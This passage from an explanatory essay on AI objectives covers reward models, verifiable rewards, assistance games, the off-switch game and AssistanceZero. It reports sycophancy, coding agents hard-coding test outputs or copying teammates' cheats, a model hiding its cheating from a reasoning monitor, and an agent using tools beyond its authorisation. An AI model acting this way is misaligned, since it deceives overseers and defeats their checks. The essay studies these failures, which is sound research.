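Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behavior.

The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and their judgement is a proxy for the quality of the answer. Suppose a flattering answer scores 3 and an honest one scores 2, because raters slightly prefer flattery. Before this training, the model flatters 10% of the time. With the usual form of penalty, the best new probability of each answer is proportional to

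(old probability) × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the model flatters 23% of the time. With β = 0.25, it flatters 86% of the time. The scores are the same in both cases, but their small error matters much more when the training pursues them harder.

In spring 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that agreed with users too readily. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users who tried it had responded well. It soon began to withdraw the changes. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked the problem to a new reward signal based on users' feedback. The feedback reflected real approval, but people sometimes like answers that are bad for them.

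This stage fits the standard model fairly well, although the objective comes from examples of human judgement instead of a designer's formula. Russell also recommends learning from people, but an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single number, with no measure of how uncertain that number is. The flattering answer scores 3 whether the reward model has learned from a thousand similar comparisons or from none, and the language model is trained the same way in both cases.

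### Rewards from an automatic check

For some problems, a program can check a model's work by comparing a maths answer with the known one, running code against its tests, or verifying a proof. The model's reward is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails, so developers need neither human raters nor a network that predicts their opinions.

In a common version of this training, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the software compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The software then makes the choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the others less likely, so the model can learn without being shown how to solve the problem.

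*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had produced over years and generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Chinese company DeepSeek obtained similar gains on problems written in ordinary mathematical language, where its model learned problem-solving strategies from the rewards.

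These tasks closely resemble games. Success is clearly defined, a computer can verify it almost instantly, and the model can fail a thousand times without hurting anyone. Russell also sees a return to older methods in how these models work. He told Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper, that for most of the period since the first language model in 1913, people saw such models as a way to predict the next word and not as a basis for intelligence. Reasoning models, he said, combine a language model with classical algorithms that work systematically through many possible steps. That description fits a system that searches for proofs better than one that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. His comparison with chess in the ERR interview applies to both kinds of system, since a player can make some moves at once but needs time for others.

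However, language models may lack one of the features that made games safe, a restricted set of actions. AlphaZero could only choose legal moves, while a model that solves programming problems usually needs to read files, edit them and run code. It can sometimes use the same tools to change the check on its answers.

### How closely the check matches the intention

Among tasks with checkable answers, a formal proof is the closest to a finished game of chess. Mathematicians write the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from what came before. Neither confident prose nor a reader's good opinion affects the result. If the checker works correctly and the proof adds no assumptions of its own, the theorem is true as written. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

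The Riemann hypothesis shows how much depends on that statement. It concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with a real part of ½. If someone forgot the exception for −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist. If they wrote "between 0 and 1" instead of "½", Lean would accept a proof of a weaker result that mathematicians have known since 1896.

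Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A sceptic didn't have to read all 17.4 million lines to know that the hypothesis was true, but could concentrate on the statement and the definitions behind it and leave the steps to the computer. Lean accepted both versions, though the difference matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to understand the argument, just as the margin of a win may matter to a spectator of AlphaGo.

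The Unique Games Conjecture takes more care to state. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 together with a Lean version, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture is about puzzles in which someone colours a set of points, and each link between two points says which colour one must have, given the colour of the other. Choose any two small positive numbers, ε and δ. The claim is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the links from puzzles where no colouring satisfies more than δ of them. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.)

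The statement must choose the number of colours after ε and δ. With ten colours, a random colouring satisfies a tenth of the links on average, so no puzzle has a best score below a tenth. A statement that fixed ten colours and then allowed δ to be 0.01 would therefore be false. The Lean version also needs formal definitions of computation and running time, and an error in those definitions could change the theorem without making any step of the proof invalid.

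Mistakes of this kind are a greater risk when the same system translates a problem into Lean and is rewarded for proving it, because a mistranslation that makes the problem easier will tend to increase its reward. Many experts will read the Lean statement of a famous theorem, but nobody is likely to read the statements of millions of training problems.

Unit tests leave more room for error. Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a function that identifies leap years and supplies three tests: 2020 is a leap year, 2023 is not, and 2024 is. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three, but gives the wrong answer for 1900. A function that only looks up those three years in a list of expected answers also passes. A test for 1900 would catch the first function, but the model could get the second to pass by adding 1900 to the list, unless the programmer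 keeps that test hidden. Even a good set of hidden tests may not check whether the code is readable, secure or fast.

A person rating a response for helpfulness has no reference answer to compare it with. The rater has to decide what counts as helpful, and may be unable to tell whether medical advice or a legal argument is right.

| Task | What earns the reward | How an unwanted result can earn it |
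|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step follows by the rules | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Maths problem with a known answer | The final answer matches | A guess or faulty reasoning reaches the right number |
| Program with unit tests | Correct output on the chosen inputs | The code fails on other inputs or contains the expected answers |
| Answer that people rate | A high rating, or a high predicted rating | The answer is pleasing or persuasive but wrong |

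### Cheating on faulty tests

Sometimes the check is wrong. Suppose a test expects an incorrect output, and seven of a model's eight attempts solve the problem properly while one cheats by returning the expected output. The cheating attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.125. The cheating attempt is 0.875 above the average, and each honest attempt is 0.125 below it. Training on this problem would therefore make cheating more likely and honest work less likely, even though the instructions forbade cheating.

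Researchers at the AI evaluation group METR and elsewhere have found coding agents that hard-code the outputs that tests check for, rewrite the test files or exploit the grading program. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reviews this work and adds 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Its instructions were not to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report the problem if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could comply by submitting correct code that failed the test, or by stopping and explaining why.

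Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, while 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to look at. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Thirty of the 68 single agents that received this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that didn't.

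When the team's shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some models were much less susceptible. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

These models' parameters stayed fixed during the experiments, and the models received no reward. Luna's behaviour depended on what it could learn about how others would treat the result. If its only objective had been to pass the tests, it should have cheated far more often when it worked alone, and a teammate's success should have made no difference if it had only been trying to obey the written rule.

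Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as a sign of permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a measure that was 0 when the model worked alone and 1 when its instructions openly permitted cheating. The measure rose to 0.49 with a cheat labeled as accepted and to 0.35 with the same cheat unlabeled.

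Agents can also learn a working method from the record. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats still copied the approach. Neither explanation is complete, however. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying who wrote it, the number who cheated rose only from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference.

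Cheating partly carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The gap nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where cheats had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated and 2% of the others did, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. So the experiments are stronger evidence that context can change which aim a model acts on than that a model acquires a lasting aim to cheat. They also covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

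Training can produce more persistent cheating. Vaid describes 2025 research by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and detect cheating. The monitor worked until they included its output in the training reward. The model could then earn more reward either by being honest or by appearing honest, and under strong optimisation it kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed its intention. Other research, including work at Anthropic that year, found that cheating learned on some tasks could spread to unrelated ones.

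Better training can also reduce the problem. When OpenAI tested its models on hard or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its permitted target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment partly to changes in how OpenAI graded the model during reinforcement learning. But a model that does well on one test may still cheat on another, as Astra did in a quarter of CheatBench's board games.

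### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a job, a problem OpenAI calls "model laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (*OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Cyprus Mail, 2026).

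Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

People want an agent to finish its work and to stay within its permissions, and these goals can conflict. Suppose an agent writing a report needs a customer list that it isn't allowed to open. It will finish the report if it opens the list, but not if it stops to ask. If the check covers only the finished report, it rewards the agent for opening the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns objectives that, like this check, leave out something people want.

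That may not be what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause, so the case shows a conflict between two things people wanted from the model, but not that a particular reward caused the conflict. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a day after dropping Astra, and said Sol did substantially better than its predecessor in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra later did well in Gray Swan's test. Engineers who expect to correct objectives through testing can count this as a success, because OpenAI found the fault before the public release.

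### The case for learning from reward

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, are much more hopeful about rewards than Russell. With two colleagues, they proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence (Silver, Singh and colleagues, *Reward is enough*, 2021).

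The paper's best evidence comes from Go. Researchers had long treated openings, tactics, the shapes of groups of stones and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning, and learned all these skills together because it needed them to win. The paper suggests the same could happen with a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. To do well, the robot would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things go, understand from conversations when a mess is likely, and encourage young children to make less mess.

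This is a hypothesis about where abilities come from, and it could be true even if the results were not good for people. A robot might teach the children to wash up or frighten them out of the kitchen, and a measure of cleanliness could score both equally. A footnote suggests that a person could judge the kitchen by inspecting it occasionally, but they would find it clean in both cases. The paper says that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal", because many different rewards would call for similar skills. If so, as Russell argues, a machine's makers can learn very little from its intelligence about whether they chose the right reward.

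*Reward is enough* partly answers Russell's difficulty by pointing out that rewards can come from people, through a thumbs-up, a questionnaire or a spoken comment. Such rewards can express goals that nobody knows how to define in advance. A single number can also combine several aims and the trade-offs between them. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that one number is enough for every ability, though it accepts the hypothesis for learning and imitation. Using several numbers would not remove Russell's difficulty, because a robot with separate scores for cleanliness, speed and energy use could still have no score for the children's feelings.

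By 2025, Silver and Sutton were addressing the problem of open-ended goals directly. They acknowledged that earlier reinforcement learning had not moved from simulations with precisely defined rewards to a reality full of "seemingly ill-defined" ones, a view close to Russell's. They propose taking rewards from the consequences of the machine's actions. An expert who rates a cake recipe on paper may miss a good one. A machine trained on such ratings cannot discover ideas that the expert fails to appreciate, but someone who eats the cake can report whether it tasted good. For other goals, the machine could measure heart rates, exam results or carbon dioxide levels.

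They also propose an adaptive reward, in which a neural network would combine these measurements according to what the user wants, and the user's satisfaction would gradually change how it combines them. Suppose a fitness assistant starts with one point per thousand steps and one point per hour of sleep. A plan with 15,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep is worth 21 points, and one with 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep is worth 18, so the assistant recommends the first. The user then complains of exhaustion, and the system raises the value of an hour of sleep to 3 points. The plans are now worth 33 and 34, so the assistant switches to the second.

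Silver and Sutton apply the same idea to the story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips. They argue that signs of human concern would change the machine's reward before it got that far. People similarly revise the goals they set for one another after someone exploits a loophole. Silver and Sutton admit that changing the reward this way offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

This adopts much of Russell's position. The weights on steps and sleep are no longer fixed, the machine keeps learning from people while it operates, and it could detect that it was causing distress and change its behavior. The designer doesn't have to foresee their own ordinary mistakes about sleep.

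But the user's satisfaction now replaces the fixed objective. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that one may view human feedback as a single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective. OpenAI's overly agreeable ChatGPT shows that this can go wrong even when a machine can only talk. A fitness assistant could improve its ratings by telling the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress. The user's satisfaction also leaves out people who never give feedback, such as the cyclist in the airport example.

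People also have to make the correction in time. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a scientific agent with a reward based on carbon dioxide levels, the same goal as in Russell's story about human extinction. People might not object to the slow social media campaign in that story, and could report being satisfied throughout. Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents work alone for long periods. They hope that slow physical experiments, such as drug trials, will limit how fast AI improves itself. Slow experiments would help with drugs, but much less with software and mathematics, where a computer can check results quickly.

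The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that the proposal doesn't explain which observations should become rewards, which should take priority when two conflict, or how the reward would adapt without drifting from what the user intended. The proposal is a short sketch, and later work might fill these gaps. A reader commenting on *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of the proposal, notes that people also learn partly from rewards, yet a captured revolutionary may choose torture over betraying a secret. This gives some reason for optimism, because some combination of learning methods must therefore be able to produce an agent that refuses an easy reward, though nobody has shown how to build one deliberately.

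Even if the adaptive reward works as intended, it changes only after the user reacts. Until the user complains, the fitness assistant has no reason to ask whether sleep matters more than steps, because its current reward function already gives an answer.

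## How uncertainty about the objective changes a machine's choices

A fitness assistant that is unsure how much its user values sleep could ask before recommending a plan. Russell wants machines to ask such questions because the answers help them achieve their objective, which makes a separate rule about asking unnecessary.

### Russell's three principles

Under the three principles in *Human Compatible*, a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

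The first principle gives the machine no interests of its own. Russell told 80,000 Hours that a machine doesn't need the duty of self-preservation found in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because it would keep itself in working order whenever that helped people. He also expects such a machine to refuse some requests. It might decline to tie someone's shoelaces, as parents eventually do with a child, because people don't want to become helpless.

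In one sense the machine still has a fixed objective, which is to serve the person's reward function, whatever that turns out to be. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of a robot that watches its owner every morning. The robot should learn that the owner wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.

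Russell calls the second principle more a statement of fact than a principle, although he credits it with the safety benefits of his approach. The third principle covers anything people do that reveals what they want, including what they say and write. An observer who sees someone take money from a cash machine assumes they wanted the money, but if the person then steps back and repeats this in front of a camera, they are probably acting in a film. Russell thinks a machine could use books to form its first guesses about people, then refine those guesses for the individual it works for.

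Under Russell's principles, feedback such as the user's satisfaction is only evidence about what the user wants, whereas in Silver and Sutton's proposal that satisfaction can become the reward. An assistant that persuaded its user to feel good about being exhausted would make that evidence unreliable without improving the plan.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expressed these ideas as a game between a person and a machine. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has these parts:

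- a set of states, S;
- a set of actions for the person, Aᴴ, and another for the machine, Aᴿ;
- the probability T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) of reaching state s′ after the two players act in state s;
- a set Θ of possible preferences, one of which, θ, is what the person really wants;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that both players share;
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and the person's preferences;
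- a discount factor γ.

The game starts with an initial state s₀ and reward parameters θ drawn from the prior. The person sees θ, while the machine has only the prior. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. They share the same reward, but the machine doesn't observe it. The best pair of policies maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

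The machine learns about θ from the person's actions, using Bayes' rule. After the person takes action aᴴ in state s, the new probability of each θ is proportional to

(old probability of θ) × (probability that someone with preferences θ would choose aᴴ in s)

In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose people make two staples if θ is below ⅓, two paperclips if it is above ⅔, and one of each otherwise. A robot that sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and ⅓, with an average of ⅙. On average, 90 staples are then worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

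The person also has a reason to teach the robot their preferences. Someone with θ = 0.49, working alone, would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. When both players choose as well as possible, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

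Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation, where a person steered a robot around a grid before the robot took over. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teacher also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's.

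### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

Once the robot has seen the person's two items, it will learn nothing more about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its best policy is then the one that maximises the average reward,

R̄(s, a) = Σ P(θ) · R(s, a; θ)

where the sum runs over the possible preferences and P(θ) is the probability that the machine gives to each. This holds because the expected value of a plan is the sum of its values under each θ, weighted by their probabilities. If those probabilities can't change during the plan, the machine may as well average the rewards first and then treat the result as a fixed objective.

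Suppose the fitness assistant correctly values a thousand steps at one point, but gives equal probability to an hour of sleep being worth one point or three.

| Plan | If sleep is worth 1 | If sleep is worth 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 steps, 6 hours of sleep | 21 | 33 | 27 |
| 10,000 steps, 8 hours of sleep | 18 | 34 | 26 |

If the assistant can't find out more, it recommends the first plan. A standard-model assistant that values sleep at exactly two points an hour also recommends that plan, because it calculates the same averages.

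If the user can answer a question, the assistant with the fixed value still has no reason to ask one, but the uncertain assistant may. It would recommend the first plan if the user said sleep was worth one point, for a total of 21, and the second if the user said three, for a total of 34. The average is 27.5, half a point higher than without asking, so the assistant should ask if the interruption would reduce the user's total by less than that.

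Decision theorists call this half point the value of information. It is never negative if the information is free and the machine uses it well, but it can be zero. If sleep were worth either one point or two, the first plan would score higher in both cases, by 21 to 18 or by 27 to 26, so the assistant would have no reason to ask even though it was still uncertain.

### The off-switch game

The same logic can give a machine a reason to let someone switch it off. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. The booking is worth U to her, and the assistant considers every value of U between −40 and +60 equally likely.

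In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a machine that is uncertain about its objective can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off.

Booking at once is worth the average of U, which is 10. Switching off is worth 0. If the assistant waits, Alice allows the booking when U is positive and switches the assistant off when U is negative. U is positive with probability 60/100 = 0.6, and its average is then 30, so waiting is worth

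0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Waiting is therefore worth 8 more than booking at once. The entire gain comes from Alice preventing bad bookings, which have a probability of 0.4 and an average value of −20.

The gain shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain, even if the average stays at 10.

| What the assistant believes about U | Book at once | Let Alice decide | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
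| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Between −10 and 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| Between 5 and 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the third row the assistant is still uncertain about U, but it is sure that Alice would approve, so it would learn nothing useful from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting for a rational person's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

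The result depends on why the machine gets switched off. Alice stops the booking 40% of the time, but only when it would be bad for her. If a power cut stopped it equally often regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the assistant should book at once instead.

The derivation assumes that the assistant's objective is Alice's payoff, which its designers have to arrange. It also assumes that Alice knows what the booking is worth to her and acts on that knowledge. An assistant certain that U = 10, but expecting her to refuse by mistake one time in twenty, would value waiting at only 9.5 and would book without her. Waiting must also gain more than the delay loses. If the hotel might fill up and the delay lowered the expected payoff by more than 8, the assistant would again book at once.

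Alice must also have the relevant information. Suppose the assistant has learned that this is the last free hotel near her meeting and can't tell her in time. She may then refuse a booking she would have wanted had she known, and the assistant serves her better by not giving her the choice. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) analyse games of this kind in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* and find that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids being switched off. This limitation is serious because people would most want an off switch for machines that know far more than they do.

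Finally, Alice's decision is the assistant's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the assistant could learn the same thing from her diary, it might disable the switch, read the diary and then decide for itself.

In the original game, somebody supplies the probabilities the machine starts with. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a machine that learns them from examples of a person's choices, such as which refunds an online shop's employee approves. They prove that if the employee is rational, the machine always stays under supervision. If the employee's reasoning is limited, the machine stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the employee wants, which an ordinary reward model doesn't do.

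### AssistanceZero

Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan for what it might learn as well as what it might do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduced the problem to one that standard planning methods could handle in principle, but those methods had to consider every rule by which a person might turn preferences into actions. With 5 actions and 20 possible preferences, there are 5²⁰ such rules, or about 95 trillion. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by using the fact that the person already knows their own preferences, θ. Even so, researchers kept working on tiny problems, usually with fewer than 20 possible goals.

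*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell also co-wrote, uses a much larger game. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, counting air, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The players can move, place blocks and break them, but can't talk. Each correct placement or removal earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point. The houses came from a collection that people had built in an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some out of training to use as tests.

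Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that adjusts an agent's behaviour directly from its rewards. The assistant didn't help at all. Early in training, most of its guesses about the house were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. After much tuning, the best version built 7% of the house. It was rewarded only for its own blocks, and the researchers note that such a reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

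AssistanceZero uses AlphaZero's search instead. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules of chess and what counts as a win. The Minecraft assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are correct. Its neural network therefore makes two predictions in addition to AlphaZero's move probabilities and estimate of future reward:

- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
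- the probability of each action that the person might take next.

When the search considers an action, it samples the person's next action from the second prediction and computes the resulting state. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses. If the network gives a location a 70% chance of being brick and a 30% chance of being empty, placing a brick there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chances are 40% and 60%, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere. During training, the software has access to the real plan and the person's real actions, so it can correct both predictions. After training, the assistant has only the history of the game to base its predictions on. A version of the network without memory, which could not use that history, contributed nothing.

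Training took far too many games for real people to play, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that only maximised reward built too fast, finishing about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for people. Models that only imitated people built too slowly, finishing at most 71% in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. The model they chose combined imitation with search and stayed close to human speed throughout.

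They used this simulated person to compare AssistanceZero with two other assistants. One learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. The other started from that model and learned to imitate an expert human assistant, which is similar to the fine-tuning that language models receive before they learn from ratings.

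| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then built a house five times each, once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They were told nothing about the assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

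The participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. In one game it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. Nobody had programmed it to treat a broken block as a correction, but the broken block changed the probabilities the assistant assigned to the houses it was considering.

These results show that a machine can plan usefully with an enormous number of possible objectives. The problem was easier than the number 10⁴⁰⁰ suggests, though, because the network predicted each location separately and needed only ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations. Separate predictions work here because the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each block. Many real preferences, such as the airport passenger's trade-off between time and risk, don't divide into separate parts like this.

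The goal was also as precise as checkmate. Each participant could see a blueprint, and a computer could check every block against it, so the experiment didn't test whether the method works for people who are unsure what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare the method with training on human ratings, because it is hard to say whether a single step to the left was helpful. Their claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception is based on theory rather than on this experiment.

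### From building blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models in the same way. Messages would be the actions, written descriptions of tasks would be the possible goals, and a second language model would simulate the user. A third would judge whether the task was done.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026) describes a training method that removes details from a request and lets the assistant ask a simulated user about them. The reward is the share of the missing details that the final result gets right. The assistant asks one question for each missing detail as long as the user's patience lasts, so the training can improve its questions but doesn't teach it when to stop asking and act.

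Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) address that decision in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They say that earlier methods, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and conversations in ordinary language. Their system, REVOIR, needs no extra training. A language model suggests several things the user might mean and weights each one. It then simulates how the user would answer a question and estimates how much the answer would improve its response. REVOIR asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time, which is the calculation the fitness assistant made about sleep.

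REVOIR was tested on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the current user's. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR, so asking more questions didn't guarantee a better result.

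REVOIR also took account of what would happen after it acted. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, some simulated users could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR asked them fewer questions, because answering and waiting for a correction was often just as informative as asking. The other methods needed more questions and corrections in total. Ordinary reasoning models didn't make this calculation on their own, and GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when it was set to reason for longer.

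The timing of a robot's guess also matters. *MindZero* (2026) points out that an assistant that waits too long to infer a person's goal has little time left to help, while one that guesses too early may have to undo its work. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that in some games the robot can identify the goal after a single action if it assumes the person is trying to communicate.

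In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. Shape A needs the next block at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief in A, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the robot's belief in A rises to

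0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still thinks B is more likely and puts a block on top, which ruins A. The person had no better move, so a robot that reasons this way can't be corrected in time. A robot that expects people to signal their goals would conclude from the same block at the side that the person wants A, because someone who wanted B could have made that obvious by putting the block on top.

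Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an exact solution for a particular class of assistance games, although the general problem remains intractable. REVOIR avoids the difficulty by looking only one question ahead, so it can't plan a series of questions that are useful only in combination. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have tested REVOIR only with language models simulating users with fixed wishes, not with real users. In 72 of 89 cases, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer.

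## Where uncertainty about the objective falls short, and the alternatives

Alice's assistant waits for her decision about the hotel because it can learn from that decision whether the booking is good for her. It has less reason to wait if she makes mistakes, if it has already learned what she wants, or if it has information she doesn't. If its model of her is wrong, it may book the hotel when it should have waited.

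### When people make mistakes

Suppose Alice decides wrongly with probability e, however much is at stake. When she decides correctly, waiting is worth 18 on average. If she always decided wrongly, she would refuse every good booking and allow every bad one, and waiting would be worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. The value of waiting is therefore

(1 − e) × 18 + e × (−8) = 18 − 26e

Booking at once is worth 10, so the assistant should wait only if e is below 8/26, or about 0.31. A more confident assistant tolerates fewer mistakes, even if it expects the same average value of 10.

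| What the assistant believes about U | Value of waiting | Waiting pays if Alice errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 18 − 26e | 31% of the time |
| Between −10 and 30 | 11.25 − 12.5e | 10% of the time |
| Between 5 and 15 | 10 − 10e | Never pays |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so offering the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

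Adults make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the person allow an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

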